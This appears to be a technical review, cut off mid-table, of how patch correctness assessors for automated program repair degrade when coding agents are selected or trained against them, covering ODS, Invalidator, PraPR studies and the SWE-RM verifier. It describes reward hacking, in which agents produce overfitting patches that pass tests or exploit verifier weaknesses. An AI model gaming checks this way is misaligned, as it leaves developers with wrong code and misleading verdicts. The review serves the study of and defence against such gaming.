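# What happens to patch correctness assessors when repair agents are optimized against them

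## Patch assessors and what optimization does to their errors

Automated program repair tools fix software bugs without a person writing the fix. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. A tool locates the lines that probably contain the fault, writes candidate changes to them, called patches, and runs the project's test suite on each patch to discard those that fail. Older tools searched through small edits or filled in repair templates. Newer ones use language models, including coding agents, in which a model explores a whole repository, edits files, runs commands and revises its work based on the results.

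All of these systems rely on tests, which check only part of what a program should do. Researchers have therefore built assessors as a further check. An assessor is any procedure, other than the task's own tests, that judges whether a patch is correct or whether the agent obtained it honestly. Assessors also make mistakes, and most published error rates describe patches that nobody had optimized against the assessor. Those rates may not hold once developers use the assessor to select an agent's patches or train the agent on its verdicts.

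### Plausible and overfitting patches

A plausible patch is a code change that passes every available test, whether or not it fixes the bug. An overfitting patch is a plausible patch that behaves incorrectly in cases the tests do not check. The function below should return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also returns zeros.

```python
# Buggy function
def get_positive(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n >= 0]

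# The only test
assert get_positive([-1, 0, 2, 5]) == [2, 5]

# Patch A (correct) changes the last line to
    return [n for n in numbers if n > 0]

# Patch B (overfitting) changes it to
    return [int(n) for n in numbers if int(n) > 0]
```

Both patches pass the test, so both are plausible. Given the list [0.5, 2.7], patch A returns it unchanged and patch B returns [2]. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found patch B's mistake in a language model's answer to a standard programming exercise whose basic tests contained only whole numbers.

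Overfitting patches are common, often more common than correct ones. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) collected patches from ten classical repair tools, all run with the same time budget on the same Java bugs. Of these patches, 129 were correct and 690 were overfitting. RepairLLaMA, a tool built on a language model, produced 63 correct patches and 107 overfitting ones, so about 37% were correct. Coding agents have the same problem on larger tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit of 877 plausible patches that three systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repository issues. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 of the patches failed.

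The same audit shows how hard it can be to decide whether a patch is correct. Automatically generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developer's own fix. The auditors read 77 of them closely, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Many papers, including *ComPass* (2026), define a correct patch as one semantically equivalent to the developer's fix, but an issue report often leaves room for several acceptable behaviours. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes one patch that three repair tools had each produced. The first tool's team had labelled it correct, the second overfitting, and the third unknown. A panel of outside experts then called it overfitting, but after an exchange of emails the second and third teams agreed that it was correct. An assessor's error rate is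 calculated from labels like these, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into it.

### Kinds of assessor

The oldest assessors use static features of a patch, which are properties of the code's text. They check for suspicious patterns, large structural departures from the original, or code that seems unnatural compared with what programmers usually write. This needs little compute and is execution-free, meaning that the assessor evaluates the patch, or the agent's record of its work, without running anything.

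Execution-based assessors run the patched program. One family compares execution traces, assuming that a good repair barely changes runs that already worked. Wu and colleagues report that PATCH-SIM, an assessor of this kind, filtered out 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. In the same study, however, it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by the projects' own developers, some because a legitimate repair had restructured the program's control flow, which violates the assumption.

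A second family of assessors generates new tests. Ye and colleagues generated theirs from the developer's fix and treated any difference in behaviour between a patch and that fix as a sign of overfitting. They caught 274 of 381 overfitting patches and wrongly flagged 6 of 257 that earlier researchers had labelled correct. These results are good, but the method needs the developer's fix, so it can be used to audit a benchmark but not to assess patches for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

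Developers train learned verifiers on labeled patches to output a verdict or a score for a new patch. Their quality depends on how well the training patches represent the patches they will assess. Language-model judges need no such training. A developer gives a general model the bug and the patch and asks whether the patch is correct. Both are usually execution-free, though a judge may also receive test results or the agent's full record.

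Every kind of patch assessor makes both false accepts, where it passes a wrong patch, and false rejects, where it rejects a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates false accepts with language-model judges and false rejects with rigid rule-based checkers. Among patch assessors, the balance between the two errors varies a good deal. Williams and colleagues found that, on the classical tools' patches, one execution-based assessor passed 65% of overfitting patches and rejected 8% of correct ones, while a language-model classifier passed 13% and rejected 55%.

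### Gates and rewards

Developers can use an assessor in two ways. The first is as a gate that accepts, rejects or chooses among finished patches without changing the agent that wrote them. A common form is best-of-n, where the agent generates n candidate patches and the one the assessor scores highest is kept.

When the assessor's score is used as a reward, reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. The agent writes patches, the assessor scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring patches become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and can be viewed as a probability distribution over the patches it might write for a given bug. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

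Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours whatever the assessor scores highly. Using the assessor to accept or reject a single patch applies little pressure, while picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 patches or running a long training run applies a lot. The concern in each case is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

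An agent that receives a verdict and revises its patch is optimizing against whatever produced the verdict, even without training or a final gate. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 repair tasks, models revised their patches against tests from e-Otter++, an automatic test generator. Before revision, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation (21.8%). After revision, 64 of 251 did (25.5%). For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Revision also increased the number of patches that passed the hidden evaluation (from 179 to 187 for Claude), but it made a pass on the generated tests weaker evidence of correctness.

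### One assessor as a gate

Suppose that 40% of an agent's plausible patches are correct, and that the assessor accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of overfitting ones. Out of 100 plausible patches, it accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 12 of the 60 overfitting ones. An accepted patch is therefore correct with probability 36/48, or 75%, compared with 40% before filtering, but the assessor also rejects four correct patches.

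The figure depends heavily on the starting mix of correct and incorrect patches. Acceptance by the assessor multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whatever those odds were. Williams and colleagues found 129 correct patches to 690 incorrect ones for classical tools. With that mix, only about 46% of the patches accepted by the same invented assessor would be correct.

Now take a bug for which the agent can produce no correct patch at all, and let it try again whenever the assessor refuses. Each wrong patch has a 20% chance of getting through. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, about 89%. The assessor is exactly as accurate as before. It has simply had ten opportunities to make its mistake, and on this bug there was nothing else for it to accept. (If the agent keeps writing nearly the same patch, the tries are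 not independent and the figure is lower.)

Real workloads mix both kinds of bugs. Suppose the 40% average comes from 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and that 80% of the agent's plausible patches are correct on the easy bugs and none are on the hard ones. The agent tries each bug until the assessor accepts a patch or the allowed tries run out.

| Tries allowed per bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
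|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 3 | 47 | 27 | 63% |
| 5 | 47 | 36 | 57% |
| 10 | 47 | 47 | 50% |

Few easy bugs remain after three tries, so almost every later acceptance is a false accept on a hard bug. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, two tries give the greatest net benefit and ten give almost none. If a wrong patch does four times as much harm, even one try does more harm than good.

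Stroebl and colleagues measured this pattern on real models. They drew 200 solutions per exercise from a standard set of short programming tasks, accepted those that passed the set's original tests, and used a much larger hidden test suite to judge whether solutions were correct. The tasks clustered into easy and hard, and the share of false accepts rose with the number of tries. When they penalized wrong solutions, the best number of tries was often below ten. With a penalty four times the reward for a correct solution, it was at most five for all four models they plotted.

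They also concluded that some weaker models could not match a stronger model's single-try accuracy, even with unlimited tries. Resampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong, so that chance limits accuracy however much compute is used, and weaker models produced false accepts at higher rates. This evidence is limited because the exercises were short functions, the gate made no false rejects, and the rise with more tries was gentle for some model families, which the researchers could not explain.

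### What training adds in the ideal case

Using an assessor as a gate only selects among patches that the agent would have written anyway, whereas training against the assessor changes which patches the agent writes. Training is worse, but how much worse depends on the setup.

Write p0 for the starting policy, so that p0(y) is the probability that it writes patch y for a given bug, and r(y) for the assessor's score. Training commonly maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from p0:

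average of r(y) under π − b · KL(π ‖ p0)

Here π is the trained policy and b sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/p0(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π more often generates patches that p0 rarely generates.

The best possible π has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to each π(y), with a constant c to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

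r(y) − b · (log(π(y)/p0(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

The ideal trained policy is the starting policy with each patch reweighted by the exponential of its score. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

With a yes/no assessor, r(y) is 1 for an accepted patch and 0 for a refused one. Every accepted patch therefore gets the same factor, exp(1/b), and every refused patch gets a factor of 1, whether or not the patch is correct. If the assessor accepts both a correct patch and an overfitting patch for the same bug, training raises their probabilities by the same factor. If the correct patch was three times as likely as the overfitting one before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

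It follows that if p0 wrote an accepted patch with probability a, the trained policy does so with probability

a · exp(1/b) / (a · exp(1/b) + 1 − a)

As b shrinks, this goes to 1, and the policy approaches p0 restricted to the patches that the assessor accepts. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to p0 of all policies that write only accepted patches. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) reaches the same kind of limit when the penalty keeps the policy close to a teacher model instead of p0. The filtered model is also the distribution of patches that a gate with unlimited tries lets through, so in the ideal case training on a yes/no assessor does nothing more than such a gate would.

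This comparison offers little reassurance, because patient gating, which resamples until the assessor accepts a patch, was already bad on hard bugs. In the invented example, the assessor accepts the untrained policy's patch for a hard bug with probability a = 0.2, and every accepted patch is wrong. The trained policy writes an accepted wrong patch 40% of the time at b = 1, 65% at b = 0.5 and 97% at b = 0.2. At b of about 0.29, a single patch from the trained policy gets past the assessor 89% of the time, as often as at least one of ten patches from the untrained policy does.

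At the limit of training, the agent writes about 47 correct patches and 53 wrong ones across all 100 bugs, and the assessor accepts all of them. That is slightly better than the untrained agent's 40 correct and 60 wrong, but the assessor can no longer filter the agent's patches. When it was used as a gate on the untrained agent's first try, it refused 52 patches, 48 of them wrong, which showed a developer where not to trust the agent. Only a different assessor could now separate the correct patches from the wrong ones, and only to the extent that the two assessors do not make shared errors, meaning mistakes on the same patch.

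### Why practice can be worse

The derivation assumes that training can reach the ideal policy, but Dymetman argues that it often cannot. If developers drop the penalty, as in some recent training recipes, every policy that writes only accepted patches earns the same perfect score, including one that writes a single accepted patch over and over. With a small penalty, the filtered model is best in principle, but a real network may be unable to represent it, because spreading probability over all accepted outputs in the right proportions is harder than memorizing one of them.

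He checked this on a toy model small enough to compute exactly, with 27 possible outputs, 9 of them valid. Training put 97% of the probability on three valid outputs when b was 0.2, and on just one when b was 0.1. The toy model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but training on this objective moved it away. He presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for larger systems, not as a theorem.

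For patches, a collapse of this kind removes the guarantee that correct and overfitting patches keep their relative odds. On an easy bug in the invented example, about 95% of accepted patches are correct under the filtered model. A collapsed policy writes only one patch, so its accepted patches are either all correct or all wrong. On easy bugs it would probably settle on the correct fix more often than not, but nothing in the reward makes it do so. Where a crude special case is easier to write than the true repair, there is some reason to expect the policy to settle on the special case instead.

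Continuous scores cause a different problem. Many learned verifiers return a number, say between 0 and 1, and developers train on it directly. The exponential then magnifies small differences. Suppose, in another invented example, that the starting policy writes a correct patch that scores 0.90 half the time, and a wrong patch that scores 0.99 one time in a thousand. At b = 0.1 the correct patch is still about 200 times as likely as the wrong one. At b = 0.01 the wrong patch is about 16 times as likely as the correct one. A yes/no verdict with any threshold below 0.90 would have kept the original ratio of 500 to 1. Calibration, the agreement between an assessor's confidence and how often it is right, offers limited protection because an assessor can be well calibrated on ordinary patches and badly wrong on the rare ones that strong optimization makes more likely.

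The standard experiment on continuous scores used text rather than code. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

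Statistical noise explains part of the shortfall. If a score is the truth plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects noise that happens to raise them. When the truth and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues did see a reversal, so something else must also have contributed. One plausible explanation is that the score tracks the truth over ordinary outputs but not at the extremes. The KL penalty did not fix this. In their runs it acted much like early stopping, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to settings. Their "truth" was itself a model, so the shape of the curve is more likely to carry over to other cases than its exact numbers.

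Hard bugs matter more in training than their share of the workload suggests. Before training, the policy in the invented example has 76% of its tries accepted on easy bugs and 20% on hard ones, so acceptance can rise by 24 percentage points on easy bugs and 80 on hard ones. With equal numbers of both, 77% of the reward still available is on the hard bugs, where only wrong patches can earn it. A developer who runs a gate can limit the damage by allowing two tries and then giving up, but a training run returns to the same hard bugs many times, and giving up earns nothing unless the developer adds a reward for it.

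False rejects also do more harm in training than at a gate. When a gate rejects a correct patch, the agent usually needs one more try. In training, the rejection makes the agent less likely to produce that patch again, so it can stop producing correct repairs of a kind the assessor tends to reject.

The last difficulty is that one network writes the patches for every bug, while the formula assumes that training can change the policy on one bug without affecting the others. Behavior that is rewarded on hard bugs, such as fitting the visible test and ignoring the general case, can spread to easy bugs that the agent used to fix correctly. Stroebl and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses instead of solving tasks robustly. A gate does not cause this spread, because accepting or rejecting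 a patch does not change the agent.

Good habits also spread from one bug to another, which is the best argument for training on an imperfect assessor. An agent that has learned from easy bugs to trace a fault to its source may begin to find correct patches for bugs that used to be hard. The invented example leaves this out because the formula only reweights patches that the starting policy could already write. The reward curve cannot show which effect is larger, since both raise acceptance, so the question needs an experiment with evidence that played no part in the training. Wu and colleagues apply this requirement strictly. They stop counting a hidden test as held-back evidence once its pass or fail verdicts influence which patches survive, even if the agent never sees the test.

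## Patch classifiers applied to repair tools they were not trained on

Training an agent against an assessor changes the patches the assessor receives. A simpler way to change them is to use a repair tool that played no part in building the assessor. Researchers have tested several patch classifiers this way, and most became less accurate, even though no one was trying to find their mistakes.

### How ODS classifies a patch

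*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presents ODS (Overfitting Detection System), which classifies Java patches without running the code. ODS parses the buggy and patched files into abstract syntax trees, which represent code as nested statements and expressions. It then identifies the insertions, deletions, updates and moves that turn the first tree into the second.

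ODS extracts 202 features from these edits and the code around them. Most of them (150) describe what the code contains. ODS checks 50 properties, such as whether the code uses a local variable or a comparison, in the changed statements, in up to three statements before them and in up to three after. Another 26 features record common repair patterns, such as wrapping a statement in a new condition or adding a null check. The remaining 26 cover context, for example whether a variable of the same type exists nearby. An ensemble of decision trees uses the features to estimate the probability that the patch is overfitting.

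None of ODS's features record what the patched program computes, so ODS can only work to the extent that correct and overfitting patches look different. It rejected three patches identical to the developers' fixes because it had no feature for the edit they made, which was to replace a method call with a call to another version of the same method.

The training data began as 62,824 patches from an earlier experiment with 11 repair tools. Ye and colleagues removed duplicates and patches that failed the projects' tests, which left 15,857 plausible patches. They then generated more tests from the developers' fixes and used the 8,299 patches that failed at least one of them as the overfitting examples. They left out the 7,558 that passed, because generated tests can miss a mistake, and used 2,003 human-written patches as the correct examples, for a total of 10,302. Every overfitting example therefore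 came from a tool and every correct one from a person. A feature that only separates tools' patches from people's would have helped ODS in training, even if it had nothing to do with correctness.

### What the 71.9% measures

The main reported accuracy of ODS is 71.9%. Ye and colleagues trained ODS on every project except one, tested it on the excluded project, and repeated this for 26 projects with 10,024 patches in total. An assessor that rejected every patch would have been 82.8% accurate on the same data, because 8,299 of the patches were overfitting.

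The two error rates are more informative. ODS accepted 81% of the correct patches and 30% of the overfitting ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of about 2.7. That is useful, but well below the 4.5 in the previous section's invented example. The test also changed only the project, since the same 11 tools wrote the overfitting patches in both the training and the test data.

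A second experiment tested ODS on patches from repair tools missing from its training data. It used 902 hand-labelled patches from 19 tools for bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. When the researchers split the patches at random, so that each tool's patches appeared in both training and test data, ODS accepted 34 of the 654 overfitting patches. When they instead left one tool out of training at a time and tested on that tool, ODS accepted a total of 134, about four times as many. It accepted about three quarters of the correct patches either way.

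Accuracy averaged 80.3% over the 19 tools but varied widely between them. ODS did worst on SequenceR, which writes patches with a neural translation model. Its accuracy there was 48%, and it accepted 38 of 56 overfitting patches. *PatchZero* (2023) uses the same design with 22 existing tools, because patches from future tools are not available.

### Invalidator and the developer's fix

An assessor based on behaviour instead of syntax might work better on patches from unfamiliar repair tools. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) runs the project's existing tests and uses the program Daikon to infer likely invariants, which are properties that held at a particular point in the code in every observed run, such as "this counter is larger when the method ends than when it started".

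Invalidator builds two sets of invariants. The first contains those that hold on the passing tests in both the buggy program and the developer's fix, and approximates behaviour a repair should preserve. The second contains those that hold on the failing tests in the buggy program but not in the developer's fix, and approximates the bug. Invalidator classifies a patch as overfitting if the patch loses any invariant from the first set or keeps any from the second.

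For example, an optimization routine in a mathematics library could loop forever, and a repair tool patched it to return after the first pass. Daikon inferred that the iteration counter increases in both the buggy program and the developer's fix, but that it increases by exactly one in the tool's version. This difference revealed that the patched routine no longer ran until it converged.

When the invariants don't show that a patch is overfitting, Invalidator uses a learned classifier that compares the text of the patch with the buggy code and with the developer's fix. On 139 test patches, the whole system accepted 23 of 109 overfitting patches and 27 of 30 correct ones. On the same patches, ODS accepted 39 overfitting patches and 25 correct ones.

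Invalidator's advantage over ODS depends on having the developer's fix, which ODS does not need, so Invalidator is limited to auditing benchmarks. Le-Cong and colleagues found that the learned classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 46% without the fix.

### Patches from an exhaustive search

The 902 patches in the ODS experiment came mostly from tools that stop at the first plausible patch they find. *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied patches from PraPR, which keeps searching after it finds a plausible patch. PraPR edits compiled Java code directly and is fast enough to try every patch its templates allow. On 796 Defects4J bugs, it produced 1,988 plausible patches, of which only 83 were correct. Two people labelled each patch by comparing it with the developer's fix, and a third settled disagreements.

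Several assessors assume that correct patches resemble the buggy code more closely than overfitting patches do. Yang and colleagues tested three similarity scores based on this assumption. In the older collection of 902 patches, correct patches were closer to the buggy code on all three scores. Among PraPR's patches, overfitting patches were slightly closer on two scores, although those differences could be due to chance, and correct patches were still closer on the third. The developers' fixes were further from the buggy code than PraPR's overfitting patches on all three scores.

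As a result, the rankings were worse for PraPR's patches. In the older collection, a developer reading a bug's patches in the order of these scores would reach the first correct one at position 2.1 to 2.8 on average, out of about nine. With PraPR's patches, the average position was 6.3 to 7.2 out of about ten, which is worse than the 5.3 or less expected from a random order.

One reason is that the scores depend on how a tool writes an edit. Replacing a condition with "false" has the same effect as deleting the block it guards, but one similarity score was 0.83 for the first version and 0.34 for the second. PraPR wrote the first version because its templates work that way, whereas in later experiments code is rewritten deliberately to change a verdict.

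ODS also did badly on PraPR's patches. The table gives error rates calculated from published counts. The first three rows use counts from Ye and colleagues, and the last uses counts from Yang and colleagues for the 395 older Defects4J bugs.

| Patches on which ODS was tested | Correct patches accepted | Overfitting patches accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by |
|---|---|---|---|
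| 902 patches, split at random | 73% | 5% | 14 |
| Same 902, each tool left out of training in turn | 76% | 20% | 3.7 |
| 10,024 patches, each project left out in turn | 81% | 30% | 2.7 |
| PraPR patches | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same patches and differ mainly in whether ODS was trained on the tool. The other two rows involve different training data, and the last is based on only 46 correct patches.

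Yang and colleagues emphasize that 84% of the patches ODS accepted from the older collection were correct, compared with 6% of those it accepted from PraPR. Much of that drop comes from the smaller share of correct patches in PraPR's output, which was under 4%, compared with 27% in the older collection. Even if ODS's error rates had not changed, only 34% of the PraPR patches it accepted would have been correct. Its error rates on PraPR's patches would have lowered the figure for the older collection to 39%. Both the scarcity of correct patches and the worse error rates had a large effect, but only the error rates are a failure of the classifier.

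That failure likely occurs because PraPR changes a single line, often swapping one variable, constant or method for another of the same type. Such an edit leaves most of ODS's features unchanged. For one bug, PraPR wrote 103 plausible patches. ODS accepted 23 of them, and 2 of those were correct.

In the same study, ODS also rejected about 43% of the developer-written fixes for Defects4J bugs, even though its original training set used 798 developer patches from that benchmark as examples of correct code. The retest may not have reproduced the original set-up exactly, which is a reason to treat the last row of the table with some caution.

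The performance of other assessors dropped less. A classifier that represents code as vectors from the language model BERT caught 78% of overfitting patches, both in its original data and among PraPR's patches for the older bugs. It caught 66% on bugs that appear only in the newer version of Defects4J. Unfamiliar bugs seem to have affected this classifier more than an unfamiliar tool did.

The performance of the execution-based assessors also changed little when the repair tool changed. Opad generates new tests and rejects any patch that makes them crash. One version caught about 14% of overfitting patches both before and after the change, and accepted nearly all the correct ones. PATCH-SIM, which compares execution traces, caught 39% of overfitting patches before and 43% after.

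The assessors had more trouble with larger edits. PATCH-SIM rejected 65 of 175 developer patches (37%), compared with 8% in its original evaluation. Le-Cong and colleagues point out that its designers had tuned its threshold on the patches they evaluated it with. Its clean early record on correct patches from repair tools therefore probably overstated its accuracy.

### Patches written by language models

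*BloomAPR* (2025) notes that relatively little assessor research has examined patches from repair tools based on language models, and that these patches can differ a good deal from those of older tools. Williams and colleagues (2026) tested five assessors on 169 plausible patches from RepairLLaMA, as well as on patches from ten classical tools. ODS was not among the five, so its accuracy on the RepairLLaMA patches is unknown.

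The next table shows three of the five. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to classify the patch, and the naturalness assessor rates code higher when it resembles what programmers usually write.

| Assessor | Patches from | Correct patches accepted | Overfitting patches accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Classical tools | 45% | 13% | 3.5 |
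| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 23% | 1.6 |
| Invalidator | Classical tools | 92% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Naturalness assessor | Classical tools | 54% | 51% | 1.1 |
| Naturalness assessor | RepairLLaMA | 79% | 77% | 1.0 |

The accuracy of LLM4PatchCorrect fell from 80% to 62%. About half of that fall would have happened even if its error rates had stayed the same, because it recognizes overfitting patches better than correct ones, and a smaller share of RepairLLaMA's patches were overfitting. The rest came from higher error rates on both kinds of patch. Williams and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each assessor's verdicts and the truth, where guessing would score zero. None of the five assessors scored significantly above zero on RepairLLaMA's patches, although LLM4PatchCorrect and Invalidator clearly had on patches from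 classical tools.

The assessors offered little help to a developer looking for one correct patch. With an assessor, the developer would read about three of RepairLLaMA's patches per bug on average. Picking patches at random gave an 85% chance of finding a correct one after reading 2.7.

These results come from one model, 50 bugs and few patches, so the individual percentages could easily shift. The Invalidator rows are also doubtful because Williams and colleagues say they excluded assessors that need the developer's fix, but Invalidator needs one according to its own paper. They do not explain how they resolved this conflict, which may account for the gap between their results and the original ones.

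Some of the apparent difference between two datasets could also come from the people who labelled them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that developers who judged patches independently agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose substantially when everyone worked from the same list of requirements for the fix.

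### A new generator as mild optimization pressure

Switching to another repair tool changes the distribution of patches, as training against an assessor does, but it is a milder change because nothing steers the patches towards the assessor's errors. The switch still cut the value of an ODS acceptance from a factor of 14 to 3.7, which suggests that the published error rates for ODS depend on which tools produced the patches.

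Some of these changes also affected how many wrong patches the assessor faced. PraPR's exhaustive search, for example, gives an assessor many more wrong patches per bug that it could mistakenly accept. Wu and colleagues describe a similar, older result from Long and Rinard, who found that plausible wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In Long and Rinard's experiments, a larger search space led to fewer correct repairs when the tool accepted an early plausible patch.

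The naturalness assessor accepted 51% of the classical tools' overfitting patches and 77% of RepairLLaMA's. Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because developers train language models to produce probable text, and the assessor rewards probable code. On this explanation, RepairLLaMA's training had in effect optimized it for something close to what the assessor measures, although nobody intended this.

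These results don't show how far an assessor's accuracy would fall if the generator adapted to it, and the measured losses are not even a safe lower bound. ODS lost accuracy on PraPR's patches largely by rejecting correct ones, but an agent rewarded by ODS would learn to avoid whatever ODS rejects, so ODS's errors would shift towards false accepts. On the bug with 103 plausible patches, an agent that began by writing all of them equally often and trained on ODS's verdict would, in the ideal case, end up writing only the 23 that ODS accepts, 21 of which are wrong.

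A KL penalty might keep an agent's patches closer to those the classifier was trained on than a new tool's patches would be, and a developer could retrain the classifier on the agent's patches as they change. Yang and colleagues reused a previously trained ODS model, so their results do not show how much accuracy retraining would recover.

None of the studies discussed here trained a repair agent, or ran a search, directly against a published classifier such as ODS and then checked the accepted patches by other means. That experiment would settle the matter. The closest work applied Anti-patterns, a fixed list of forbidden edits such as deleting a control statement, inside search-based repair tools. Yang and colleagues report that this work found the rules improved the tools' patches. As a separate assessor, the same rules caught 33% of overfitting patches in the older collection and 19%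 of PraPR's. But the rules only block edits, and the search was not rewarded for finding wrong patches that they allow.

There is therefore only indirect evidence of what happens to patch classifiers when an agent is rewarded for getting an incorrect patch accepted. It comes from other kinds of assessor, beginning with the learned verifiers that developers use to select and train coding agents.

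## SWE-RM: one learned verifier used for selection and for training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used learned verifiers both to select patches for real repository issues and to reward repair agents during training. Two verifiers were equally good at choosing patches, but when they were used as rewards, training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

### How SWE-RM scores an agent's record

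SWE-RM is a language model that Shum and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, fine-tuned to judge coding agents. Its input is the whole record of an agent's work on an issue, including every command and its output, followed by the final patch. The prompt ends by asking whether the agent resolved the issue, and the model answers YES or NO. The score comes from the probabilities of those two answers:

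score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. SWE-RM is called execution-free because it runs nothing itself, but it reads the output of whatever the agent ran, so the agent produces much of the evidence about its own patch.

The training data came from more than 400,000 records of two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4 working on issues, though only about 100,000 of the records were usable. Shum and colleagues labelled a record YES if its patch passed tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. An overfitting patch that passes these tests is therefore labelled YES, and a correct patch that fails them is labelled NO.

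*SWE-RM* acknowledges that its labels are noisy. It drops issues that no attempt solved, because these often have unfair tests, and expects a large and varied dataset to average out the remaining mistakes. Averaging should work for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. If the tests rarely check unusual inputs, patches that mishandle them will mostly be labeled YES, and the verifier will learn to accept such patches. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a later verifier of agents' records, also relies on unit-test results, which provide the reward for 91.3% of its training data.

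### Choosing among 32 candidates

To test selection, Shum and colleagues had each agent attempt all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 32 times and kept the attempt that SWE-RM scored highest for each issue. Qwen3-Coder-Max passed the benchmark's tests on 67.0% of issues with a single attempt and on 74.6% with selection. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, went from 51.6% to 62.0%.

Selecting among the same 32 attempts from Qwen3-Coder-Max with older execution-free verifiers gave worse results than making one attempt and keeping it. Selection reached 65.4% with a verifier from the SWE-Gym project and 66.2% with one from the DeepSWE project. Part of the reason is that these verifiers cannot process long records. When Shum and colleagues limited their verifier to 32,000 tokens (word pieces), it could score only 12.5% of the records, and selection reached 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens,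 it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%.

As the number of candidates grew, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 records generally chose better, while those trained on fewer than about 5,000 could choose worse.

This can happen because best-of-n always picks the patch with the highest score. Suppose half of an agent's patches are wrong, and one wrong patch in a hundred gets a freak score, higher than that of any correct patch. Of four candidates, about two are wrong, so a freak score decides the choice about 2% of the time. Of 32 candidates, about 16 are wrong, and the figure rises to 15%. Four candidates already include a correct patch 94% of the time, so adding more mainly increases the chance of a freak score. The verifier's average accuracy would hardly reflect the problem, because only one patch in 200 has such a score.

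### Two measures of a verifier's scores

Selection depends on the top score, but training uses all of them. Shum and colleagues therefore measured two other properties of their verifiers.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. To calculate calibration error, patches with similar scores are grouped together. The error is the average gap between each group's average score and its share of correct patches, weighted by group size.

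Here is an invented example with four patches for one bug.

| Patch | Score from verifier X | Score from verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct patch 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong patch 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both verifiers choose patch 1, which is correct, so they look equally good at selection. Pairing each correct patch with each wrong one gives four pairs. X scores the correct patch higher in all four, for an AUC of 1, and Y does so in two, for an AUC of 0.5. When patches are grouped by whether they score above or below 0.5, X has a calibration error of 0.15 and Y has one of 0.55.

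The difference matters in training because common algorithms compare each attempt with others at the same task. Shum and colleagues had the policy make 16 attempts at each issue, then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the standard deviation. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In the example, the average score from Y is 0.65, so training on Y would make both wrong patches more likely and would reduce the likelihood of correct patch 2 the most.

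### The collapse

The central comparison is between two early versions of the verifier, A and B, each trained on 20,000 records. Shum and colleagues report the following results.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
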